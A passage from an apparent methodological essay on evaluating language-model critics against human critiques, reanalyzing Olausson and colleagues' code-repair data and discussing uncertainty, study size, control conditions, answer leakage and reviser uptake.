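Olausson's participants could run the code and search the web, while GPT-4 had to work from the text, so the 19-point gap partly reflects the ability to run code. Searching could also turn up the answers, because many competition problems have published solutions. A comparison of critics in 2026 should give the machine critic the same tools as the humans, which is now easy, and block both from pages with solutions.

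### Which answers they criticize

To save the participants time, Olausson and colleagues skewed the tasks towards easy ones. Introductory problems make up 14 of the 20 tasks, but only 60 of the 300 in the paper's main experiments, which follow the proportions of APPS as a whole. Weighting the three difficulty levels by those proportions lowers the ceiling:

human = 0.2 × 62.2 + 0.6 × 45.7 + 0.2 × 14.7 = 42.8%

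GPT-4 = 0.2 × 42.6 + 0.6 × 19.3 + 0.2 × 3.7 = 20.9%

The ceiling falls by about 10 points, so "about 53%" is a poor estimate of the most GPT-4 could achieve on APPS with human help. The estimate of how far people were ahead changes little, rising from 19.3 to 21.9 points.

The reweighted figures are fragile because three interview tasks now count for 60% of the result. Olausson and colleagues also noted that the relative advantage of human critiques grows with difficulty, from about 1.5 times GPT-4's pass rate on introductory tasks to 4 times on competition tasks. That pattern is plausible, but 31 of the 33 additional passing repairs that human critiques produced over GPT-4's on competition tasks came from a single task. An experimenter interested in hard problems therefore has to collect human critiques of them.

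### How long they have

The participants had about an hour for five programs, or 12 minutes per program, and received a $15 gift card. The researchers did not record how long anyone took, so it is impossible to tell whether the failed critiques came from people who ran out of time or couldn't find the error.

Tighter time limits produce much shorter critiques. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 annotators spent a median of 82 seconds on each example, including writing comments on the story's problems. The comments averaged 57 characters, roughly one short sentence. HelpSteer3's critiques averaged 438 characters, and its coding critiques 519. By contrast, *TasteVal* paid its experts to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. Long critiques aren't always practical, and in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026)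 designed their questions to take finance professionals under five minutes.

More time should help most when the critic has to work something out, such as a subtle bug, and least when the flaw is obvious. A small pilot can test this by giving some critics 5 minutes and others 20, then comparing the revised answers. If the longer limit still improves the repairs, a ceiling measured under the shorter one would reflect how long the critics worked as much as how skilled they were. Recording the time spent on each critique takes little effort and lets readers compare it with the machine critic's computing budget.

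### How many critiques, and which score to report

Olausson and colleagues used two critics per program and averaged the results to reduce the effect of differences in skill and writing style. Those differences were large. Here are four of the 40 programs, with the number of passing repairs out of 25 for each critique.

| Task and program | GPT-4, first | GPT-4, second | Human, first | Human, second |
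|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4333 A | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 4514 B | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 4704 A | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 4855 A | 0 | 1 | 17 | 25 |

On three programs, one person's critique led to a correct repair every time and the other person's never did. Such a program counts as half solved if the two results are averaged, and as solved if only the better critique is used. The argument for using the better critique is that it shows what a competent critic can achieve.

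The second kind of ceiling sums the higher of the two human counts for each program, which gives 642 out of a possible 1,000, or 64.2%. The lower counts add up to 410. The same calculations for GPT-4 complete the table.

| | Average of two (%) | Better of two (%) | Worse of two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human critiques | 52.6 | 64.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4 critiques | 33.3 | 42.8 | 23.8 |
| Gap (points) | 19.3 | 21.4 | 17.2 |

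The gap between human and GPT-4 critiques is fairly stable when both sides use the average critique or both use the better one, but it changes a great deal when the two sides differ. The better human critique beats the average GPT-4 critique by 30.9 points, while the average human critique beats the better GPT-4 critique by only 9.8. When a paper compares the best of several human critiques with a single machine critique, or the reverse, that choice largely determines the result.

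Which rule to use depends on what the ceiling is for. The average estimates the result of a single comment from a typical critic in this group, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to replace that critic with a machine. The better of two is closer to the best possible score, S*, and suits someone who wants to know how much room for improvement is left. *TasteVal* takes the second approach, using the best of at least two human attempts at each task as its expert baseline. A best-of score tends to rise with the number of attempts, so every answer should get the same number, and the paper should state it.

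Taking the better of two critiques' scores also exaggerates the ceiling, because even if the critiques are equally good, one will produce a few more passing repairs by chance. Choosing the better critique on half of the repairs and scoring it on the other half avoids this. The effect is small in Olausson's data, where four fifths of the rise from average to best comes from nine programs on which the two people's counts of passing repairs differed by at least 15 out of 25. Chance rarely produces differences that large.

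Judges find it hard to choose the better critique before any repairs exist. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), three doctoral students compared critiques and the resulting revisions. Any two students agreed on the better revision in 73.5 to 79.5% of cases, but on the better critique in only 58.5 to 63%.

The reviser could also get all the critiques at once. The human editors in HelpSteer3 worked this way, because Wang and colleagues found that people who agree on how good an answer is may still point to different faults. This makes sense for essays or reports with many independent flaws, but for a program with one bug, a wrong critique next to a right one could confuse the reviser. If the human condition uses pooled critiques, the machine condition has to pool the same number.

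Agreement between critics can't replace any of these scores. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) measured how similar people's critiques of the same photograph are, and warned that the result "is not a ceiling". A machine critique can resemble the human critiques more than they resemble each other just by covering more topics. Similarity is also weak evidence of whether a critique helps to fix anything.

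### How uncertain the gap is

The 2,000 repairs in each condition come from 20 tasks, with two programs per task, two critiques per program, and 25 repairs per critique. If a task is too hard for GPT-4, all 100 repairs based on human critiques are likely to fail together. Treating the repairs as independent would give the 19.3-point gap a margin of error of only 3 points, so it is safer to treat the experiment as 20 observations, one per task.

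Each task has 100 repairs from human critiques and 100 from GPT-4's. Subtracting one count of passing repairs from the other gives the gap for that task in percentage points. From largest to smallest, the 20 gaps are

82, 65, 52, 40, 31, 27, 24, 22, 21, 18, 6, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −3, −4

Their mean is 19.3 and their standard deviation is 24.5. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks:

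24.5 / √20 = 5.5

For 20 observations, a 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors on either side of the mean:

19.3 ± 2.09 × 5.5 = 7.8 to 30.8

People's true lead on tasks like these could plausibly be from about 8 to 31 points. The standard error is more than three times what it would be if the repairs were independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found a similar ratio on a popular benchmark whose questions come in related groups.

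The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. People did better on 14 tasks and GPT-4 on two. If their critiques were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in a thousand. Of the 40 programs, people did better on 20, GPT-4 did better on 5, and 15 were ties. In nine of the ties no repair passed with any critique, and in another four every repair passed, so about a third of the programs gave no evidence of whose critiques were better.

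Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. Each participant criticized programs from five different tasks, so one unusually good or bad critic affects five of the 20 observations. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring this. In one of their simulated comparisons, with 5,000 human ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when they treated the ratings of each item as coming from separate people, and 0.045 when they tracked who had rated what. The table in Olausson's appendix doesn't show who wrote each critique, so readers can't use it to make this correction. Publishing an anonymous code for each critic would make it possible.

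The standard formulas are also less accurate on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. With 20 tasks and such uneven gaps, a few tasks can change the mean a lot. Removing the one with a gap of 82 points lowers it to 16.0.

### How many tasks to use

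The spread between tasks gives a rough idea of how large a new study has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d points at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks should be about

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the gaps between tasks. With Olausson's value of 24.5, the formula gives these numbers.

| True gap (points) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
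| 20 | 12 |
| 10 | 47 |
| 5 | 188 |
| 2 | 1,175 |

Twenty tasks were enough to show that people outperformed GPT-4 in 2023, but researchers now tend to ask whether a current critic has reached the ceiling or is still 5 points short, and twenty tasks would be too few to tell. The standard deviation may be smaller when the two critics are closely matched, so a pilot on the actual critics is a better guide than this table. *STREAM* recommends doing this kind of calculation before recruiting people for a human baseline.

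Human critiques are the expensive part, so it matters how an experimenter spreads them. The main trade-off is between more critiques per answer and more tasks, and Olausson's data allow an estimate. Half the squared difference between two critiques' pass rates on the same program estimates the variance of a single critique. Averaged over the 40 programs, this comes to 838 for people and 757 for GPT-4, in squared percentage points. Each task's gap averages four critiques from each side, so their contribution is

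(838 + 757) / 4 = 399

The total variance of the 20 gaps is 24.5², or about 600, so variation between critiques accounts for about two thirds of it. Real differences between tasks account for most of the remaining 200. More repairs per critique would barely help, because chance differences among the 25 repairs make up only about 2% of the 838.

With these estimates it is possible to compare designs that use the same 80 human critiques.

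| Design | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks, two programs each, two human and two GPT-4 critiques per program | ±11.5 |
| The same, with many GPT-4 critiques per program | ±9.5 |
| 80 tasks, one program each, one human and many GPT-4 critiques per program | ±7.2 |

The estimates are rough because they come from only 20 tasks, but their direction makes sense. Machine critiques are easy to produce, so there is little reason to stop at two, while human critiques are more useful when each one covers a new task. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found something similar for emotion labels. At all 15 labeling budgets it tested, spreading the labels over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was significant at 14.

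Pandita and colleagues recommend the opposite, more raters per item, but the measures that benefit most compare a model with the whole range of human opinion. A ceiling based on an average doesn't require that range for every answer. A best-of-two ceiling needs two critiques per answer, as does any estimate of how much critics differ. A reasonable compromise is to collect one critique for most answers and two, from different people, for a random subset.

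## Choosing the comparison conditions

A reviser given a human critique gets a diagnosis, a second attempt, extra computing time, a signal that its first answer was wrong, and sometimes the correct answer. Any of these can raise the score, so a gold-feedback result alone doesn't show how much the diagnosis contributed. Control conditions give the reviser some of these advantages without the others.

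### A second attempt

The simplest rival explanation for an improvement after critique is that the reviser would have fixed the answer anyway on a second look. Having the model revise without a critique tests this, as it did in RL4F, provided it starts from the same first answers as in the other conditions. In *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026), GPT-4o revised its ideas in response to several kinds of feedback, and in a neutral condition it received only the instruction "Revise your proposal: write an improved version." Only one of the feedback conditions started from the same first drafts as the neutral condition, which made the other comparisons noisier.

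Another possibility is that any use of the extra computing time would have helped as much. To test this, the researcher discards the faulty answer and gives the model as many fresh attempts as would use the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the critique and revision. If an answer takes 500 tokens, a critique 400 and a revision 600, the control should get two fresh answers. Olausson and colleagues also compared repair with fresh samples at an equal budget. A human critique has no token count, so the researcher can match only the reviser's computing and should report the person's time and pay separately.

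Fresh attempts can be a strong baseline for critique-guided revisions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Splitting a fixed token budget across ten independent attempts, instead of using it on one long attempt, raised the share of questions solved from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. A question counted as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, which is generous unless there is a way to identify the successful attempt. If a comparison scores fresh attempts this way, it should score revisions the same way.

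In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) directly compared new attempts made with and without a critique. They trained a critic alongside an agent that shops on a simulated website (WebShop) or carries out simulated science experiments (SciWorld). After a first attempt, the agent made eight more, either with no critique or with the critic's advice added to the task. The table shows how much the average score of those eight attempts exceeded the first attempt's score.

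| Environment | Stage of training | Fresh attempts | Attempts with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Early | +0.81 | +6.54 |
| WebShop | Middle | +0.59 | +5.42 |
| WebShop | Late | +0.23 | +7.54 |
| SciWorld | Early | +0.32 | +2.82 |
| SciWorld | Middle | +0.43 | +3.65 |
| SciWorld | Late | +0.34 | +3.78 |

The critiques clearly helped, but this control is weaker than it looks. Eight new attempts by the same agent should score about the same on average as its first, so the control's gain was almost guaranteed to be near zero. Comparing the best attempt from each condition would have been a harder test. The critic also saw the official score and the scoring criteria, while the control agent saw neither. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the critic passing on this information. A third condition that gave the agent the score and criteria without a critique would have measured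 that effect.

### Knowing that the answer is wrong

A critique of a faulty answer tells the reviser that the answer is faulty, which a plain instruction to improve does not. If an experiment contains only faulty answers, a critic can supply this information without reading any of them. To control for this, one condition gives the reviser only the message "Your answer is wrong." This message is a minimal kind of oracle feedback, since producing it requires the correct answer or a test.

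McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such a signal helps the same six models. In one condition, the models were told after each submission whether it was correct. In the other, they were told only "Your answer has been saved." Both messages were followed by an invitation to refine the answer or try a different approach, for up to 999 submissions. The table shows the gain in percentage points from the first submission to the highest level reached.

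| Benchmark | No feedback | Told whether correct |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 |

On HealthBench, the models received their point score instead of being told whether they were right or wrong. The effect of feedback was statistically significant only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The experiment may have missed smaller effects on the other benchmarks, especially FrontierMath, where it used only 12 problems.

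The scoring probably understates the signal's value for ordinary repair. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct submission, even if a model without feedback later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission in the no-feedback condition, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. But a single round of repair gives the signal fewer chances to help than a long series of submissions. The 16-point difference on Humanity's Last Exam is still large enough that a gold-feedback study on similar questions should include this condition, since a critic that objects to everything could otherwise look skilled.

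The signal that an answer is wrong can also reveal the right one. For a yes-or-no question, it always does. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model with repeated attempts could keep guessing until it found the right option.

### Critiques of other answers

Any critique might help a little by prompting the reviser to work more carefully, or by including general advice such as "check the edge cases." Researchers can test for this by shuffling the critiques so that the reviser reads one written for a different answer. Shuffling keeps the critiques' authors, style and average length the same. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* sets out a full version of this design for writing tasks. It compares no critique, one fixed generic critique, shuffled critiques and matched critiques, with the same first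 drafts, reviser, prompt and judge throughout.

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind with human critiques in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*. They gave CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, 974 basic Python tasks and sampled 30 programs for each. On 321 tasks, all 30 failed. Paid annotators then looked at up to ten failed programs per task, chose one that seemed easy to fix, and wrote one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to fix it. They also corrected the program with as few edits as possible.

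The researchers gave these critiques to the same model and had it revise the programs. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single revision passes all the tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does.

| What the reviser read | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The program and its own critique | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| The program and an unrelated critique | 0.4 | 4.0 |

Relevance clearly mattered, since pass@10 fell by 71% when the critiques were unrelated. But an unrelated critique can also mislead the reviser, so the 9.8-point difference could combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Chen and colleagues didn't run a no-critique condition, which would have separated the two effects.

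Their other figures roughly show what a fresh start would have achieved. The model solved 63% of all tasks within ten samples and 67% within 30. If the share had kept rising at the same rate with each doubling of the samples, ten more samples would have solved about another 1% of all tasks, or 3% of the unsolved ones. That is close to the 4.0% solved with unrelated critiques, so the unrelated critiques probably did little harm, and most of the 9.8 points probably came from relevant advice.

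The reviser limited the score more. Chen and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 44 examples, each containing a faulty program, a human critique and a human correction. Training raised its pass@1 on 128 other tasks from 2% to 19% and its pass@10 from 13.8% to 47%. A ceiling measured with the untrained reviser would have made the same kind of human critique look almost worthless. But some of the improvement may have nothing to do with critiques, because the training examples also taught the model to make small repairs to Python programs. Repeating the shuffled test with the trained reviser would have shown how much of the 19% depended on reading the critique.

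Shuffling critiques across a whole dataset is a fairly easy test to pass, because a capable reviser will ignore a critique about sorting a list when the program adds numbers. A harder control uses a critique of a different wrong answer to the same question. In the pen example, a critique of an answer that didn't subtract the cost from $25 would remind the reviser what the question asks, but would not mention the fraction of a pack. If such critiques worked as well as matched ones, the critics would be giving hints about the question instead of diagnosing the answer. Olausson and colleagues had two faulty programs for every task, so a study with their design could run this control by swapping the two programs' critiques.

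These controls are informative only if the task leaves room for improvement. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) describes models trained on about 10,000 problems with relevant critiques, critiques from unrelated problems, or a fixed sentence saying that the answer was incorrect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three models scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7%. The model scored 85.3% before this training, so the result can't show whether the relevance of the critiques matters.

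### Human feedback against model feedback in 2023

Chen and colleagues also compared human feedback with feedback from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. They trained one copy of CodeGen-Mono on 78 working programs that the trained reviser had produced from human critiques. They trained another copy on working programs from InstructGPT, which had written both the critiques and the revisions after seeing one or two worked examples. The table shows how well each model solved 100 test tasks without feedback.

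| Training data | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 59 |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22 | 63 |
| InstructGPT's critiques and revisions (one example) | 19 | 55 |
| InstructGPT's critiques and revisions (two examples) | 25 | 59 |
| Human-written revisions | 33 | 68 |
| The trained reviser's programs, based on human critiques | 36 | 68 |

The gap between 36% and InstructGPT's scores of 19% and 25% doesn't measure the difference between human and machine critiques, because InstructGPT replaced both the human critic and the trained reviser. Chen and colleagues noticed that its revisions were often correct even when its critiques were wrong, so the critiques may have had little influence on the programs. Giving InstructGPT's critiques to the trained reviser would have been a better comparison, although that reviser had learned from human critiques and might have handled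 human ones better. The model trained directly on human-written revisions scored 33%, and with 100 test tasks, the 3-point gap between it and the best model could easily be noise.

Chen and colleagues also filtered the two sets of critiques differently. They kept a human critique only if they judged it correct, the annotator's own correction passed the tests, and the correction changed less than half of the program. InstructGPT's critiques didn't have to meet these standards. In a sample of 50 from each source, 14% of InstructGPT's critiques said nothing needed fixing and 8% were unrelated to the program. None of the human critiques had either fault, but the filter would have removed any that did. A fair comparison applies the same filter to both sources or to neither. Using no filter is closer to real use, where nobody checks each critique before the reviser uses it.

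This kind of human data is expensive. Annotators received $23 per example and took 27 minutes on average. The fastest tenth finished within 4 minutes, and the slowest tenth needed 43 or more. At those rates, the 195 examples that passed the filter cost about $4,500 and took about 88 hours. The $23 covered both a critique and a corrected program, so critiques alone should cost less. Olausson's participants received about $3 per program for critiques without corrections.

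### Critique length

Human critiques in the study averaged 69 words, and InstructGPT's averaged 24. In the samples of 50, the human critiques also addressed more bugs, an average of 1.8 compared with 1.1. The extra words could have helped the reviser by describing more bugs or by explaining each one more fully. They could also have hurt, because the trained reviser succeeded less often when a critique covered several bugs, though programs with several bugs are presumably harder to fix anyway.

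Longer critiques were associated with better repairs in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a study of models that build web pages. Revised pages scored 38.5 on average after the critic's shortest critiques and 54.0 after its longest. The researchers call this result descriptive because they didn't control critique length. The critic may, for example, have written more about pages whose faults were easier to describe and fix.

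Matching the critiques for length removes this explanation. The easiest way is to give people and machines the same word limit. If the critiques already exist, a model can shorten the longer set. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), on machine translation, shortens critiques to about 45% of their original length while keeping the score, the main problem and the main recommendation. A similar rewrite would cut Chen's average human critique to about 31 words, close to InstructGPT's 24. Shortening one side is better than padding the other, because padding gives the reviser more text but no more information.

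Length can also be a real part of a critic's advantage. A person may write 69 words because they found two bugs, and cutting the critique to 24 words could remove the description of one. The unmatched comparison therefore suits someone choosing between two critics, while the length-matched comparison helps explain why one did better. A study should report both comparisons if the two sources differ greatly in length.

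### Answer leakage

Answer leakage, where a critique gives away the correct answer, can be explicit, as in "the answer should be $5," or indirect. In the pen example, "Five packs cost $20, so subtract 20 from 25" never states the answer but leaves the reviser only a trivial step.

In practice, critiques do leak the correct answer, sometimes against instructions. One of the critics in *DeepCritic* (2025) was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length. The prompt told it to stop at the first incorrect step, but it often continued to the end of the problem and produced the correct answer. The researchers marked the affected repair scores as biased. Those scores could reflect the model's skill at solving problems rather than at criticizing solutions.

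People also give away answers in their critiques, so they need rules as much as machines do. Chen and colleagues allowed annotators to name variables and functions but told them not to include whole lines of code. For example, annotators could say to use a particular library function to get the largest numbers, but could not spell out the line the program should return. The permitted critique still gives away most of the repair. Explaining a fix to code is hard to separate from supplying it, which is another reason to publish the rule with examples.

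Masking removes leaked answers before the reviser reads the critique. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) defines leakage as explicitly revealing the correct answer and masks the parts of a message that do so. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also masks answers in its critiques. A simple search for the answer can mask too much or too little. Searching for "5" in the pen example would damage a harmless mention of $25, while searching for "$5" would miss "subtract 20 from 25." A person or a model should therefore check a sample of the masked critiques for answers that a reader could still work out. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the critic removes a comment that contains the reference answer only if the answer doesn't already appear in the solution under review. This exception is sensible because repeating the answer would reveal nothing new.

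The same paper separates the answer from the diagnosis when using feedback to train a model. One version of the training supplies the critique without the answer, another supplies the answer without the critique, and a third gives only a generic instruction to check the reasoning and redo it. A repair study can use the same conditions. If revisions based on the bare answer score as well as revisions based on the full critique, the test can't show that the diagnosis was useful. If masking the answer in the critique barely lowers the score, leaked answers weren't the main reason the critiques worked.

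Researchers should report the scores before and after masking. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026), in which people revise their own answers, reports a similar comparison that excludes feedback that leaked the answer. The most effective kind of feedback stayed the same, but two differences were no longer statistically significant.

### Written critiques against votes

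Collecting written critiques takes longer than asking people which answer they prefer. In November 2026, Ling and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether the extra effort improves revisions. They recruited 411 finance professionals and collected 3,853 critiques of answers to 520 questions about public companies. For each question, participants compared three chatbots' answers, voted for the best, and wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it. They earned $15 for ten questions, or $1.50 per critique.

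A language model then revised the answers in two ways. For the critique-guided version, it received a summary of the professionals' written comments. For the vote-guided version, it was told only which answer had won and had to infer what made that answer good and what could strengthen it. Another 100 professionals rated the winning answers to 50 questions alongside both revisions, without knowing which was which, producing 500 sets of ratings.

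| Version | Mean rating (1–10) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 6.87 | 2.09 |
| Critique-guided revision | 7.33 | 1.84 |
| Vote-guided revision | 7.29 | 1.88 |

Both revisions were significantly better than the original, but the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.70).

The p-value gives a rough idea of how large a difference the study could have missed. With 500 paired ratings, a p-value of 0.70 corresponds to a difference of about 0.39 standard errors. The observed difference was 0.04 points, so the standard error is about

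0.04 / 0.39 = 0.10

and a 95% interval for the true difference is about

0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.10 = −0.16 to 0.24

The written comments are therefore unlikely to have added more than about a quarter of a point on average. But the critique-guided revisions gained only 0.46 points over the originals, so the comments could account for half of that gain. The calculation also treats the 500 sets of ratings as independent, although each person supplied five of them, so the real interval is probably wider. To conclude that votes are as good as comments, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand the largest difference that wouldn't matter and then rule out anything larger.

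The two conditions also used different prompts, which is a more basic problem. The critique-guided prompt told the model to keep what the professionals had praised and apply their suggestions. The vote-guided prompt told it to add outside knowledge and industry best practices. If the comments and the instruction to add outside knowledge helped equally, the conditions would have tied. Using the same prompt for both, with the comments as the only difference, would have avoided this.

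Several features of the study also made the comments less likely to help. Ling and colleagues tested the 50 questions with the strongest agreement about the best answer, each with at least eight votes for the winner. Votes are probably most informative in such cases, while comments may be more useful when experts disagree and someone has to explain why. The comments were also short, with suggestions for improvement averaging 12 words and about a third of them blank or no more than five words long. The winning answers were already good, which left less to fix.

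The average may hide differences between questions. The critique-guided version had the highest mean rating on 22 questions, the original on 18 and the vote-guided version on 10. For a question about the average profit margin of T-Mobile US, the professionals' suggestions included putting the most recent year first and adding a chart. The critique-guided revision scored 8.3 on that question, the vote-guided one 7.8 and the original 5.7. Each question had only about ten raters, though, so many of these rankings could be due to chance.

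The study had no condition where the model was simply told to improve an answer. The vote-guided condition came close, because the model learned little from the vote on a winning answer beyond the fact that people had preferred it. The tie suggests that brief comments added little to a detailed request for improvement. It doesn't show how much a simple "improve this answer" would have achieved, so the professionals' votes and comments might have contributed a lot or almost nothing. It also doesn't show that machine critiques match human ones, since the vote-guided model wrote no separate critique and worked from human votes. The raters judged how good the answers seemed, and Ling and colleagues warn against relying on the method where facts or figures must be exact.

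### A minimal set of conditions

Six conditions are enough for most gold-feedback studies. All six should use the same questions and the same model to write the final answers. All except the fresh-answers condition should also use the same faulty answers and revision prompt. The shuffled condition reuses the human critiques, so it requires little beyond computing. The scores below are invented and assume that every first answer was wrong.

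| Condition | Question | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers at equal cost | Would the model do as well by starting again? | 38 |
| No-critique revision | How often does the reviser fix the answer unaided? | 40 |
| Only told that the answer is wrong | How much does it help to know that there is a mistake? | 48 |
| Human critiques of other answers | Does the critique have to be about this answer? | 46 |
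| Machine critiques, answer masked | How much does the machine's diagnosis help? | 55 |
| Human critiques, answer masked | How much does a person's diagnosis help? | 60 |

The machine critic closes (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 75% of the gap when the baseline is revision without a critique, and (55 − 48) / (60 − 48) = 58% when the baseline is the bare "wrong" signal. The second figure measures diagnosis better because it excludes the 8 points that any critic could gain by objecting to every answer.

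## Checking whether the reviser can use good feedback

In the invented results above, the machine critic came within 5 points of the human critics. This small gap could mean that the machine critic is nearly as good as a person, or that the reviser made little use of either's critiques. A reviser that ignores critiques gets the same score whoever writes them. Adding a condition with oracle feedback, written with access to the correct answer, helps distinguish these cases. The table shows four invented studies, each with a 2-point gap between human and machine critiques.

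| Explanation for the small gap | No critique (%) | Machine (%) | Human (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine critic is nearly as good as people | 40 | 58 | 60 | 85 |
| Neither critic helps much | 40 | 42 | 44 | 85 |
| The reviser can't use critiques | 40 | 41 | 43 | 45 |
| The reviser doesn't need critiques | 88 | 89 | 91 | 92 |

Without the oracle column, a study with two poor critics looks the same as one with a poor reviser.

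Both kinds of reviser problem occur in practice. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), models wrote software tests and revised them using the execution results. Compared with fresh attempts, this feedback seemed to hurt one model by 6.1 points and help another by 2.7, but placebo feedback had almost the same effects. With real feedback, the first model scored 0.1 points higher than with the placebo (95% interval −1.6 to 1.8), and the second scored 0.5 points lower. At the other extreme, *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked models to play students with a particular misconception. Models that could already solve the problem usually changed their answer whatever the feedback said.

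### Accuracy and uptake

A simple formula separates the critic's contribution from the reviser's:

s = a·u + (1 − a)·w

Here s is the repair rate, or the share of faulty answers that the reviser fixes, and a is the share of critiques that are accurate. The reviser's repair rate is u after an accurate critique and w after an inaccurate one. If u and w are the same for human and machine critiques, the gap is

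s(human) − s(machine) = (a(human) − a(machine)) × (u − w)

The gap is therefore small if the critics are about equally accurate, or if accuracy makes little difference to the reviser.

In the study with 16 programmers, the share of critiques that were not obviously wrong gives a = 73/80 = 0.91 for people and 48/80 = 0.60 for GPT-4. To work out how much of the 19.3-point gap between their repair rates (52.6% and 33.3%) comes from accuracy, one has to assume a value for w. Suppose that inaccurate critiques never lead to a repair, so w = 0. GPT-4's results then imply

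u = 0.333 / 0.60 = 0.555

and raising its accuracy to the human level would add

(0.9125 − 0.60) × 0.555 = 17.3 points

But a wrong critique need not be fatal, because the reviser may find the real bug itself. If w is 0.2, then

u = (0.333 − 0.40 × 0.2) / 0.60 = 0.422

(0.9125 − 0.60) × (0.422 − 0.2) = 6.9 points

Accuracy explains about 17 of the 19 points in one case and 7 in the other. The rest would have to come from other advantages of the human critiques, such as clearer advice. Calculating u from the human results instead gives 18 and 11 points, so the estimate also depends on which results are used to calculate u. No single pair of values fits both repair rates exactly, because w would have to be −4%, but with only 20 tasks, chance could easily account for that.

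The most doubtful assumption is that u and w are the same for both critics. Harder programs get more wrong critiques and are also harder to repair, which can make accuracy look useful when it isn't. For example, a reviser might ignore every critique and fix 60% of easy programs and 10% of hard ones. If a critic comments on equal numbers of each and is accurate on 90% of the easy programs and 30% of the hard ones, the reviser will fix 47.5% of the programs with accurate critiques and 16% of the others. That would look like a 31-point gain from accuracy.

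Comparing accurate and inaccurate critiques of the same answer avoids this problem. The programming study's four critiques per program would allow this comparison. The formula also treats every accurate critique as equally useful, although one might identify the faulty line and another might note only that the logic is wrong.

An experimenter can estimate u and w more directly by controlling the critiques. Oracle feedback should be accurate nearly every time, so the repair rate with it is close to u. Critiques written for a different wrong answer to the same question give a rough estimate of w, although a plausible but mistaken critique may mislead the reviser more than an irrelevant one.

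Stronger revisers may also be harder to mislead. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) gave models the same verdict every time, whether or not it was true. GPT-5 mini lost at most 2.5 points, while the older o4-mini lost up to 12.8. In a separate analysis, feedback accounted for 47.7% of the cases where a wrong answer became right, so the no-critique baseline still matters.

### Feedback from a critic that has the answer

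*Feedback Friction* tested how well revisers use feedback when the critic knows the correct answer. The revisers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), trivia and multiplication. After each wrong answer, the reviser received feedback and tried again with its earlier attempts in view, for up to ten rounds. It stopped once it was right, so accuracy could not fall.

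The researchers compared three types of feedback:

- Binary feedback said only that the answer was wrong.
- For self-generated feedback, the reviser model wrote a critique of its own answer with access to the correct one.
- For strong-model feedback, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the critique from the same information.

The instructions told the critic not to reveal the answer, and a filter masked any answers it revealed anyway. For multiple-choice questions, the filter removed the correct letter in all its usual formats. For multiplication, it also removed intermediate products, because leaving them in would have reduced the task to addition.

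The written critiques helped considerably. Llama-4-Maverick solved about 47% of the AIME problems with binary feedback and 73% with strong-model feedback. On GPQA, it solved 86% and 96.5%. The revisers were evidently using the content of the critiques, but their progress usually slowed after two to four rounds. With strong-model feedback, even the best revisers finished 15 to 25 points below their target accuracy on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

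The target accuracy is what an ideal reviser would reach by making full use of the feedback. The paper doesn't give a formula, but a footnote explains that poor feedback lowers the target. It therefore seems to be 100% minus the share of questions that stayed unsolved because of poor feedback or other problems outside the reviser's control. If so, the shortfall is

shortfall = r × (1 − A)

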